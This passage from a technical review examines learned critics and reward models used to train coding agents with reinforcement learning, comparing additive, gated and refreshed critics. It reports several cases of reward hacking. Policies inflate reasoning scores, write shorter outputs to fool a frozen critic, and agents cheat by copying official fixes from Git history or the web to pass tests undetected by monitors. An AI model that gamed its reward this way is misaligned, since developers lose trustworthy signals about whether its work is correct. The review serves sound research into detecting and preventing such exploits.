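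Skywork's lead at selection is also inconsistent. On CodeContests problems, AceCodeRM was better than Skywork at selecting among programs written by DeepSeek-Coder (23.85 to 21.76) and narrowly better among those written by Llama 3.1. It is safest to treat the two as about equally good at selection, which leaves the large difference in their training results unexplained.

One likely cause is that the reward models scored different kinds of programs in selection and in training. For its main selection tests, *CodeScaler* used a coding model already trained with reinforcement learning. Training began with a base model that wrote many broken or fragmentary programs. Overrating such programs does little harm in selection when few of them appear, but in training it reinforces them from the first step.

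As a judge on the Themis benchmark, CodeScaler beats Skywork, the model it was retrained from, by only 0.17 points. The same retraining added 6.6 points when the model was used as a reward. It seems to help CodeScaler judge the kind of program that this policy writes on this kind of problem, which a general benchmark doesn't measure.

### The AUC of 0.879

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler had an AUC of 0.879 on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote while training on DeepCoder. CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same model and problem set, so it was almost certainly trained on these problems. It may also have been trained on some of the same programs, because Zhu and colleagues don't describe holding any out for this test. The AUC therefore measures how well CodeScaler judges programs for familiar problems, and probably overstates how well it would judge programs for new ones.

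CodeScaler reports an AUC of 0.990 on held-out examples, but that set includes programs written for other problems, which are much easier to reject than a nearly correct solution. It also reports that the top-scored program in a group was correct 79.8 percent of the time. To interpret that figure, we would need to know what share of the programs in those groups were correct. If 70 percent were, a random choice would have done nearly as well.

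Training the policy on problems new to CodeScaler gives better evidence of generalization. CodeScaler's rewards beat those from synthetic tests on both of the other problem sets, and adding 20,000 problems without tests improved the policy further.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from CodeScaler's errors that it partly rewards length rather than quality. In one problem, a program must move black balls to the right of a row and white balls to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a 661-character program that solved the reverse task scored 7.53. Across many groups, wrong programs that ranked first were 28 percent longer than correct programs that ranked first, and the reasoning before them was 38 percent longer.

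That may be true, but harder problems also need longer programs and produce more failures. The longer reasoning points towards this second explanation, because CodeScaler scores only the extracted code during training, not the reasoning. Comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same problem would separate the two explanations. Even if the length bias is real, there was no sign that the policy exploited it in the 650-step run.

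### What carries over to repositories

The syntax check transfers easily, since a developer can give zero reward to a patch that doesn't apply or that leaves a file unparseable. But most of the damaging patches in earlier sections would still pass, including the invoice patch with the wrong exchange rate, which is valid Python.

The principle behind the check is more useful than the check itself. When a quick rule-based test can prove that an attempt is worthless, that attempt should receive a lower reward than any other, whatever the critic's score. For repository issues, such a test could cover patches that change no working code, and it might have removed some of the short submissions in SWE-World. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a similar repair for agents that use tools. A language-model grader had penalized invalid tool calls too little, which contributed to repeated collapses of the reward.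 The developers strengthened the execution checks, shortened attempts, and ended any attempt with a malformed call at zero reward. Training then stayed stable for the 100 steps they report. Because they made the changes together, it is unclear which mattered most.

Agents can also cheat in repositories in ways they can't on contest problems. *Maco-RL* found agents copying official fixes from a project's Git history. Because a copied fix is correct, it would pass the tests and score well with a critic, so the only remedy is to block access to those fixes.

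Training the critic on rollouts from an earlier run looks like the most valuable part of the recipe, but it also takes the most work to transfer to repositories. The earlier run needs test rewards, which means first building thousands of working environments. The critic could then score issues in projects without environments, much as CodeScaler scored the 20,000 problems without tests. But those problems closely resembled the ones it had learned from, and each came with a complete statement of the task, whereas a patch critic has to work out much of the intended behaviour from code it may not have been shown.

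The Themis results suggest that this step is large. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models did substantially worse on bug fixes from GitHub commits than on contest code. Each commit changed only one file, so the fixes were still simpler than many patches a coding agent submits.

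## Adding the critic's score to test results, or gating it

A developer who has tests for some issues can combine them with a critic. One option is to add the critic's score to the test result, as Shum and colleagues did with SWE-RM. Another is gating, in which the critic's score counts only for attempts that pass the tests. A third is to use the critic only on issues that have no tests. Adding and gating differ mainly in how they treat attempts that fail the tests, where a critic can help most but also do the most damage.

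### How addition treats failing patches

SWE-RM's bonus of 1 for passing the tests keeps a failing patch from earning more than a passing one. But the update depends on how far each reward is from the group's mean, and a failing patch can still be above the mean. This can happen when the critic gives a low score to the only patch in the group that passes and a high score to one that fails.

| Patch | Passes? | Critic's score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, score added | Advantage, score gated |
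|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.2 | +1.73 | +1.28 | +1.73 |
| 2 | no | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.67 | −0.58 |
| 3 | no | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.98 | −0.58 |
| 4 | no | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.98 | −0.58 |

With tests alone, the update discourages all three failing patches. With the critic's score added, it reinforces one of them.

When every patch in a group fails, the tests have no influence at all. Suppose the critic scores four failing patches at 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15:

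mean = 0.12, standard deviation = 0.0187

advantages = −1.07, 0, −0.53, +1.60

The critic rates all four patches as very unlikely to be correct, and its scores differ by at most 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives the fourth patch an advantage almost as large as the +1.73 that the only correct patch in a group of four earns from tests, so training strongly reinforces it. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.03 and 0.75. Sun and colleagues left the division out of their recipe for SWE-World.

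Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on code for graphics processors, gives an example with a 6 percent success rate and groups of eight, where about 61 percent of groups contain no success.

Sampling more attempts helps less than the formula implies. On the repository tasks in *SWE-growth* (2026), 49.4 percent of groups of four attempts contained both successes and failures, compared with 55.3 percent of groups of eight. If every task had been equally hard, doubling the group size would have raised the share to about 74 percent, so many of the tasks must be far too hard or far too easy for the model. On 22.8 percent of the tasks, all eight attempts failed although a teacher model succeeded at least half the time. With an additive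 reward, the critic's score would be the only training signal on those tasks. Shum and colleagues left out the hardest issues, which probably kept many such groups out of SWE-RM's hybrid run.

### What a gate gives up

Gating gives all four failing patches a reward of 0, so their advantages are also 0 and the group has no effect on the policy. This keeps the critic from reinforcing a wrong patch, but it also keeps the agent from learning from patches that were nearly correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed. This is only a correlation, and a weaker checkpoint would fail on more problems anyway, so the result doesn't show how much a signal from these groups would help.

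Failed attempts can also be useful without a critic. In *FC-SWE* (2026), after a failure, the agent starts again from a clean repository with the failed patch and the test feedback to read.

Even with the gate, when every patch passes, only the critic's score makes their rewards differ. If the four patches above had all passed, their rewards would be 1.10, 1.12, 1.11 and 1.15, and their advantages would be the same as before. The update would discourage two working patches. This usually does less harm because, if the tests are right, the policy shifts towards other patches that work.

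### ReCode

The clearest comparison of adding and gating used short programming problems, not repository patches. In *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes out its reasoning before its program, and they rewarded the reasoning separately. They published a revised version in July 2026 as *ReCode*, which keeps the gate and the benchmark they built but renames the training method consistency-gated GRPO. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), describes the same experiment under the older name.

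The learned scorer reads only the reasoning. Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for contest problems, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one. The damage could be a misstated constraint, a missing step or an irrelevant digression. They trained the scorer to rate the improved version above the original, and both above the damaged one. The labels came from how each text was made, not from test results.

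The scorer was weak at judging reasoning that a model had written normally. The team collected 187 pairs, each with sound reasoning behind a program that passed its tests and flawed reasoning behind one that failed. In the 2025 version, the 7-billion-parameter scorer preferred the sound reasoning in 58.3 percent of pairs, the same as GPT-4-Turbo. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The gated reward is

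reward = format + tests + tests × reasoning score

Format is 1 if the response has the required structure, tests is 1 if the program passes every test, and the reasoning score is between 0 and 1. A failing program makes the last term zero, however good its reasoning looks. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model with this reward for 1,600 steps, sampling eight responses per problem and using no KL penalty. These are the percentages of problems solved in the 2025 version:

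| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| MBPP | 83.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| MBPP+ | 71.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
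| Average | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

The gated reward never did worse than tests alone, and its average was 2.5 points higher. But almost two thirds of that gain comes from the easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems. The percentages there are consistent with sets of 41 and 53 problems, which would make the difference only seven problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 2026 version reports a somewhat larger relative improvement over the starting model, 16.1 percent instead of 13.9 percent.

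On easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, the model used fewer tokens on average than the one trained on tests alone, so it didn't raise its reasoning score by padding. On easy problems, it averaged 324 tokens, compared with 427.

Fan and colleagues then added the reasoning score directly, whether or not the program passed. Within 50 steps the score was close to its maximum of 1.0, while the model's performance stagnated. This is reward hacking but not quite overoptimization, because performance didn't fall. With the weights in the formula above, a passing program would still have earned at least as much as a failing one, as in SWE-RM, but this didn't prevent the reward hacking.

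One reason is that the policy can rewrite its reasoning without improving the program. Another is that reasoning quality, as judged by a language model, is only weakly related to whether the program works. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the reasoning behind 33,146 solutions, and it found flaws for 62 percent of the passing programs and 66 percent of the failing ones. Programs whose reasoning it judged flawless passed 27 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the others. Fan and colleagues stress that the association is highly statistically significant, but even a small difference is in a sample this large. A policy whose reasoning always satisfied such a judge might write only slightly better programs.

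Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate, which multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests that the program passes. Over the first 500 steps, it did consistently worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate. They attribute this to reasoning scores being unreliable when the code is faulty.

It is harder to explain why SWE-RM's additive reward did better than tests alone. The more likely of two explanations is that SWE-RM learned from test results to predict whether a patch works, and reads the patch as well as the agent's messages, so raising its score would more often require a better patch. If so, whether adding a critic's score to test results is safe depends mostly on the critic. The other explanation is that the run, at about 100 steps, was too short for exploitation to appear, but exploitation took only 50 steps in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

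Adding rewards together can hurt performance even without a learned critic. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on short programs with rewards for format, syntax and passing tests. One was DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, which writes a program by repeatedly refining a whole draft. It solved 65.2 percent of HumanEval before training, 59.1 percent after training on tests alone and 48.8 percent after training on the sum of the three rewards. When the team introduced the rewards one at a time, with tests last, it solved up to 61.6 percent. A Qwen coding model, which writes from left to right, showed no similar drop when trained on the sum.

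### Scoring only the failures

Two other experiments point the opposite way from gating, because the learned scores helped most on the failures. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, worked on mathematics, with a rule-based answer checker in place of tests. They found that simply blending a reward model's scores with the checker's verdicts destabilized training. Their method instead rescales the scores separately for each verdict:

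accepted answers: between 1 − β and 1 + β

rejected answers: between −α and α

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 62.0 on problems with easily checked answers, compared with 58.3 when trained with the checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. On problems whose answers are hard to check, the averages were 66.3, 57.1 and 54.6. In a separate comparison, grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. Grading only the rejected answers raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the others.

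Adding the critic's score may help partly by correcting the checker's errors. One checker that Tao and colleagues examined accepted only 38.6 percent of correct answers on hard-to-check problems, so many of the answers it marked wrong were right. A patch critic could similarly give credit to correct fixes that a repository's tests reject, whereas a gate would discard them.

On easily checked problems, Tao and colleagues got the best results with a narrow range, α = 0.05. This limits the reward model's influence when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, but not when every answer fails, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels α. The four scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15 would produce the same advantages with α at 0.05 or 0.5.

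Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tested a similar idea on repository issues. The model being trained is also the judge. It compares pairs of attempts at the same issue that had the same test result, and the training code turns its preferences into a small bonus or penalty, at most 0.15 for failing attempts. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 270 steps.

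| Attempts that the judge ranks | Average success rate | Solved in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests only) | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passing only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passing and failing | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failing only | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| None (random bonuses) | 30.9% | 42.8% |

Using the critic to rank only the passing attempts is closest to a gate, and it helped least. The differences are small, but ranking the failures also beat tests alone in all six combinations of model, training length and issue benchmark that Wu and colleagues report.

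The random bonuses left the average success rate almost unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that random errors mostly slow learning, and it suggests that the main danger in a group of failures is an error that recurs across issues. But the random bonuses lowered the share of issues solved in at least one of three tries.

Wu and colleagues' judge was also harder to exploit than Fan and colleagues' scorer. The scorer read only the agent's thinking, while the judge was given the agent's actions, their results and the reference patch, but not the thinking. An agent would have to change what it does in the repository, not just how it explains itself, to win the judge's comparisons.

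Wu and colleagues set the bonus to zero for attempts that the judge ranks close to the group's average. This doesn't filter out groups whose attempts are all about equally bad, because their method measures closeness in the group's own standard deviations. With their settings, the four scores above would become −0.15, 0, 0 and +0.15. A cutoff in the critic's own units would work better here. For example, a developer could skip any group of failures whose scores span less than 0.1.

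### Using the critic only where tests are absent

Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward for repository issues whenever tests are available, with learned scores in a supporting role. For issues without tests, the critic could supply the whole reward. This mixture is easy to set up because all attempts in a group address the same issue and so have the same scorer. The group-relative advantage removes any difference in scale between the critic and the tests.

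Including issues with tests in training might also limit overoptimization on issues without them. If the critic overrates a habit that breaks code, the agent loses reward for that habit wherever tests catch it. But an agent can often see whether a repository has a working test suite, so it could learn to keep the habit only in repositories without one.

The experiments on code don't settle how well this works. When Zhu and colleagues trained with CodeScaler, they used the critic on problems with tests as well as on those without. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with their repository checklists to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

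If the code can run but has no tests, a model can write some. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used tests from a 4-billion-parameter model to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, with gains comparable to those from ground-truth labels. Generated tests can be wrong, but a program still has to run and produce the expected output to pass them. This approach doesn't help if nobody can get the repository to run.

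### Mistakes that the critic learns from the tests

Hybrid rewards work best when the critic and the tests make different mistakes, but a critic trained on test results may repeat the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues trained one such critic, SWE-RM, and note that most training data for software engineering tasks comes from automated pipelines that don't check test quality. *BoostAPR* (2026), which covers program repair, also uses test results to train its two reward models, one that scores whole patches and one that scores individual lines.

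A quirk of one test suite probably does little harm, because the critic is trained on many repositories. A gap that many test suites share is more serious. If tests often check only that a crash has stopped, patches that merely hide the crash will count as correct in many repositories, and the critic will learn to score them highly. The invoice patch with the wrong exchange rate would then pass a weak test and get a high score from the critic. Its reward would be near 2 under SWE-RM's formula, and a gate wouldn't prevent this.

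Suppose the tests accept 10 of 100 wrong patches, and the critic overrates 27 of the 100. If these errors are independent, the critic will overrate about 3 of the 10 wrong patches that pass the tests, and it can rank the other 7 below correct ones. If the critic learned its errors from the tests, it may overrate all 10.

Fan and colleagues' scorer and Wu and colleagues' judge didn't learn from test labels, so their mistakes are less likely to match those of the tests. Both have other weaknesses, because the scorer learned from texts rewritten by a language model and the judge is the model being trained.

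None of these experiments measured how often the critic and the tests make the same errors, but a developer could do so without any reinforcement learning. The developer would take patches that passed the original tests and relabel them with a stronger test suite, such as the one from SWE-ABS. They would then calculate the critic's AUC on those patches, comparing only patches for the same issue. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the critic can't identify the incorrect patches that the tests miss.

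## Retraining the critic as the policy changes

As training changes the patches an agent writes, a critic's accuracy on the starting agent's patches becomes a poorer guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Critic refreshing means retraining the critic on the agent's recent outputs during the run. Experiments on text, mathematics and short programs suggest that this helps, but no published reinforcement learning run on repository patches appears to have refreshed a learned critic.

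### Why a fixed critic decays

A critic learns little about behaviour that is rare in its training data. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting agent's patches silences an error with a fallback value. A critic trained on 20,000 of that agent's attempts is trained on only about 20 such patches. If reinforcement learning raises the share to 30 percent, the critic has to score about 300 of them in every thousand attempts. Labelling a thousand attempts from the updated agent would add about 300 examples to the training data.

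A critic can also fail when it scores attempts by a different agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used critics to choose among four attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. One critic beat random choice by 7.0 points on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Training changes a policy gradually, but it may eventually move the policy just as far from the data the critic was trained on.

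### The refresh loop

Refreshing repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current critic for a set number of updates.
2. Sample attempts from the updated policy.
3. Label some of them, usually by running tests.
4. Retrain the critic with the new labels.
5. Resume training the policy against the new critic.

The developer has to decide which attempts to label. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the critic's current accuracy. Labelling the highest-scoring attempts finds more of the false positives that training would reinforce.

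Another option is to label the attempts the critic is unsure about. Bai, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), for proposed improvements to machine-learning programs rather than for patches. They used the critic's score as the reward when the critic was confident and ran real experiments otherwise. This allowed 2.75 times as many policy updates for the same verification budget, which suggests that slightly more than a third of the proposals still needed an experiment. However, a policy that has learned to exploit a critic produces wrong outputs that the critic scores confidently, so this rule would never check them.

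Retraining can also damage the critic. Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a critic that reasoned freely about whether a proposal would help. Its accuracy fell from 54.6 to 40.3 percent as it learned superficial shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 55.6 to 60.7 percent for a critic that had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria.

The developer must also decide whether to keep old labels and whether to restart the policy. The best evidence on both comes from text.

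### Four rounds of retraining on text answers

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model trained on people's preferences. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger gold reward model in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. None of the tests involved code.

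In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. A new proxy learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues varied what they carried from one round to the next, and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

| Carried between rounds | Options | Result |
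|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | Newest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Policy | Restart from the original model, continue from the last policy, or blend their weights | Restarting was the most reliable |

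The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round when all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted. Wolf and colleagues show this in plots but don't quantify it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting model. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances under all three ways of combining the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

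Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. A proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons held up much better than the first-round proxy, which also had 1,000. Keeping all the comparisons worked better still, but it also gave the fourth proxy four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues didn't train a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so the benefit of keeping old data is hard to separate from the benefit of having more data.

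Some runs that continued from the last policy never recovered. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that combined comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy improved every round, so the new proxies were good enough to learn from. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform. Training with a better critic can't reinforce good answers if the policy no longer produces them. Blending the old and new weights improved results on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

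Restarting from the original model discards useful learning along with the exploits, and relearning is slow for a coding agent whose attempts take more than half an hour each. Developers could instead return to the last checkpoint before held-out test results began to fall, which would require less retraining. This is untested, but Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for developers who don't restart from the original model.

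### Updating the critic without fresh labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the policy's internal activations as it processes an answer. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the text and gives them more weight as training goes on. Only this module and the final scoring layer are updated, so the updates take little compute.

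Huang and colleagues tested R2M on dialogue and summarization, not code. R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percent on a dialogue benchmark and by 6.3 percent on summaries, compared with the same training method with an ordinary reward model.

R2M's weakness is how it chooses training examples. It takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest in each group and trains the model to prefer the first. If a patch critic gave a convincing wrong patch 0.9 and a correct one 0.3, this update would widen the gap. Hidden states can indicate that the policy has changed, but not which patch works.

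Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, also update the reward model at every step, but they check answers to math problems with a separate rule-based program, which compares each final answer with the known one. The program misses many correct answers, but 96 percent of the answers it accepted in a preliminary test were right. Cooper trains the reward model on pairs, each made up of an accepted answer and a wrong version written by another language model. Hong and colleagues report less reward hacking and a gain of 0.54 percent in average accuracy for a small Qwen model. But the policy doesn't write the wrong versions, so they may not include an exploit it has just found.

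### RLAC, where the critic has to name an error

In *RLAC* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues had the critic name one way in which an output probably fails, rather than score the output. An external checker then decides whether the critic is right. The critic might pick out a doubtful fact in a biography or propose a test case for a program. It earns a reward if the output fails the check, and the generator (the policy) earns one if the output passes. Both models train on the results. A wrong program can earn a reward only if the critic fails to propose a test that exposes it.

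The code experiments used short programs from AceCoder's problem set, not repository patches. The table gives average benchmark scores for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding models.

| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCodeRM as reward | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Tests as reward | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC ran 192,000 test cases, while training with ordinary test rewards ran 7.86 million. Much of the difference is because RLAC trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran about 96 test cases, compared with about 357 for ordinary test rewards.

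Wu, Zhang and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether retraining it mattered. The share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The share could fall because the programs had fewer errors left, but the generator improved less with the frozen critic, reaching 92.1 percent on HumanEval compared with 93.3 percent with the retrained critic. That difference is only two of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the detection rates are better evidence of decay than the final scores.

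When writing biographies, the generator learned to exploit the frozen critic by making fewer claims. The share of correct facts was about the same with either critic (0.825 frozen, 0.817 retrained), but the biographies contained about 21.5 facts with the frozen critic and 26.4 with the retrained one. The agent in SWE-World similarly learned to submit short patches.

RLAC would still need environments for repository issues, because the checker would have to run each proposed test. It would also need a way to determine the correct result.

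### The Qwen Team's case for evolving verifiers

In June 2026, the Qwen Team argued in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves. The team reasons that people rarely state everything they want from a program, so tests, checklists and reward models each capture only part of it. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs that satisfy the verifier without satisfying the user. A stronger policy finds more of these outputs, or it passes so consistently that the scores no longer separate good work from better work. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves.

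The argument makes it plausible that every imperfect verifier eventually fails, but it doesn't establish when. A fixed critic only has to stay reliable for the length of the training run, and CodeScaler, which was trained on programs from an earlier run, stayed reliable for 650 steps. The argument also doesn't show that a revised verifier will be better. The team several times rewrote the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole code repositories. The agent picked the best of a few candidates 67.4 percent of the time with the fourth version, but only 59.6 percent of the time with the more detailed fifth.

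The team's most relevant evidence comes from training agents on repository issues, with rewards based on tests and no learned critic. The agents had learned to cheat, for example by looking up the original fix online. The team built a monitor that searched each trajectory for a list of suspicious patterns and penalized the agent for any match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspected recent trajectories and added new forms of cheating to the list. This is the same refresh loop, but it updates a list of patterns instead of a critic. The table shows percentages of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks.

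| | No monitor | Monitor updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, monitor not triggered | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests, monitor triggered | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

The total fell, as one would expect if many of the unmonitored agent's passes came from cheating. But the team didn't compare the updated monitor with a fixed one, so the result is evidence for monitoring, but not for updating the monitor in particular. The same monitor was also used both to penalize cheating and to measure it, so if the agent learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed, those attempts were counted as clean. The team's web-page experiment doesn't show whether updating helps either, because it compared different kinds of judge rather than fixed and updated versions of the same one.

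### What labelling 5 percent of attempts costs

Fresh labels usually come from running tests, which a critic lets developers avoid. Suppose a training run makes 16 attempts at each of 64 issues per step, or 1,024 attempts, and the developer labels 5 percent of them, about 51. Over 100 steps, the developer labels about 5,100 attempts instead of 102,400. If each test run takes a minute, labelling takes about 85 machine-hours instead of 1,700.

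The number of environments may fall much less. If the developer picks the 51 attempts at random, the attempts will cover about 36 of the 64 issues, and each of those issues needs a working environment. Labelling every attempt at three issues uses about the same number of test runs and needs only three environments. It also yields more pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same issue, the comparison that group-relative training depends on. The table assumes that 40 percent of attempts are correct.

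| Attempts labelled in one step | Environments needed | Correct–incorrect pairs at the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| 51 at random | About 36 | About 9 |
| All 16 at each of 3 issues | 3 | About 173 |

If every step used new issues, 100 steps would require about 3,600 environments with random labelling and 300 with whole groups. At the roughly $20 per environment that Fu and colleagues reported, these would cost about $72,000 and $6,000. Automated builders can be far cheaper when they succeed. Labelling whole groups covers only three issues per step, however, which may not reveal an exploit that works only in other kinds of repository.

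The choice of which attempts to label also affects how quickly a developer finds an exploit. If 2 percent of attempts contain one, labeling 51 random attempts per step will turn up about one example. If those attempts all score in the critic's top tenth, labeling 51 attempts from that tenth will turn up about ten. A developer could split the labeling budget between random and high-scoring attempts, and use only the random ones to estimate overall accuracy.

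A developer who has built an environment for an issue can also use its tests as the reward for that issue, since running them takes little time compared with generating the attempts. Refreshing the critic is therefore most useful when most training issues have no environment. The critic then has to learn from repositories with tests and apply what it learned to repositories without them.

That transfer may fail. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes a critic that scored the planned paths of driving policies. Before the training loop began, its false-positive rate was 16 percent on the loop's own data and 38 percent in Boston, a city it hadn't trained on. In control runs that refreshed the critic with labels from other places, its rank correlation with the true score in Boston was between 0.13 and 0.44, lower than before the loop.

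### Labels from production

Developers can get labels without running tests by observing what users do with an agent's code. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), published in March, describes a critic trained partly on such data. Wang, Chen and colleagues divided 38,241 real conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They used two kinds of label. One records whether the project merged the pull request (the proposed change) that contained the agent's code. The other is code survival:

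survival = agent's lines that remain in the merged change / all lines the agent wrote for that segment

Only 6 percent of segments had a merge label, and only 4 percent had a survival label. A language model therefore marked every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. The critic learned to predict these features along with the outcomes, so it could also train on segments that had no outcome label.

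Critics trained only on benchmark attempts did slightly worse than chance on the production data, with AUCs of 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merging. Training with production labels and the 24 features raised the AUCs to 0.69 and 0.58. OpenHands concludes that survival is the better label, but the critics predicted different outcomes, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable. Without the features, the AUCs were almost equal (0.65 and 0.64). On 148 SWE-bench issues with both successful and failed attempts, the survival critic picked a correct attempt from eight in 73.8 percent of cases and the merge critic in 72.1 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice.

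Production labels are also biased. Wrong code can survive because nobody notices the error, and the invoice patch with the false exchange rate might survive for months. Users sometimes delete correct code because their plans change. A merge label applies to every segment behind a pull request, including work that someone later rewrote. Segments that produced no traceable commit get no survival label, so the survival labels probably leave out many abandoned attempts. Users' follow-up replies are more often negative than positive, by 20.0 percent to 3.5 percent in a set of coding conversations that the Qwen Team analysed.

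Timing also makes production labels less suited to refreshing a critic within a run than to retraining it between releases. The labels describe the agent that users already have, and they arrive only after a project has reviewed the code it wrote. A policy halfway through training may have found an exploit that the released agent never uses, and the developer could get production labels for that exploit only by giving users the faulty agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues used their critic to select attempts and fine-tuning examples, but didn't test it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

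### How refreshing can fail

Refreshing the critic may only replace one exploit with another. For example, a refreshed critic might reject patches that silence an error with a fallback value, and the policy might then learn to catch the error and ignore it. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge only under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, and reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. Refreshes can also come too late. In SWE-World's failed run, the length of attempts collapsed after 20 steps, before a 50-step schedule would have triggered its first refresh.

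A retrained critic can also lose its ability to detect old exploits. Once the policy stops writing fallback patches, recent attempts contain no examples of them. If the developer discards the old labels, the critic may start to accept fallback patches again, and the policy can resume writing them. Keeping all the labels is the simplest protection. Shum and colleagues also found that a critic trained on a mixture of Qwen and Claude attempts had a higher AUC than one trained on either alone.

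Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, explicitly guard against forgetting. Their system keeps a list of criteria for an agent's typical failures. It makes a criterion dormant when the failure stops appearing and reactivates it if the failure returns. The criteria guide changes to the agent's tools and instructions, not to its weights. On held-out SWE-bench issues, a Qwen agent improved with this system solved 63.9 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the best alternative. Those percentages would fit a set of 36 issues, in which case the difference is two issues.

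The hardest failure to notice is a critic learning to accept the policy's mistakes as correct, which can happen whenever its labels depend on what the policy usually does. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a verifier on reasoning problems by labeling the policy's most common answer as correct. If 12 of 16 attempts at the invoice issue used the false exchange rate, this rule would label those 12 correct and any proper fix wrong. *CoVerRL* reports that its verifier gets better at filtering out such repeated errors during training, but the verifier can learn this only if the most common answer is right often enough on other problems.

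Weak tests cause the same failure, because they accept some wrong patches and each refresh trains the critic on more of these patches labelled as correct. More labels from the same tests can't fix this, so the developer needs stronger tests for a sample of the accepted patches, or people to read them. It would also help to keep a fixed set of known bad patches out of the critic's training data and score them after every refresh. A rising score would show that the critic had begun to accept an old exploit again.
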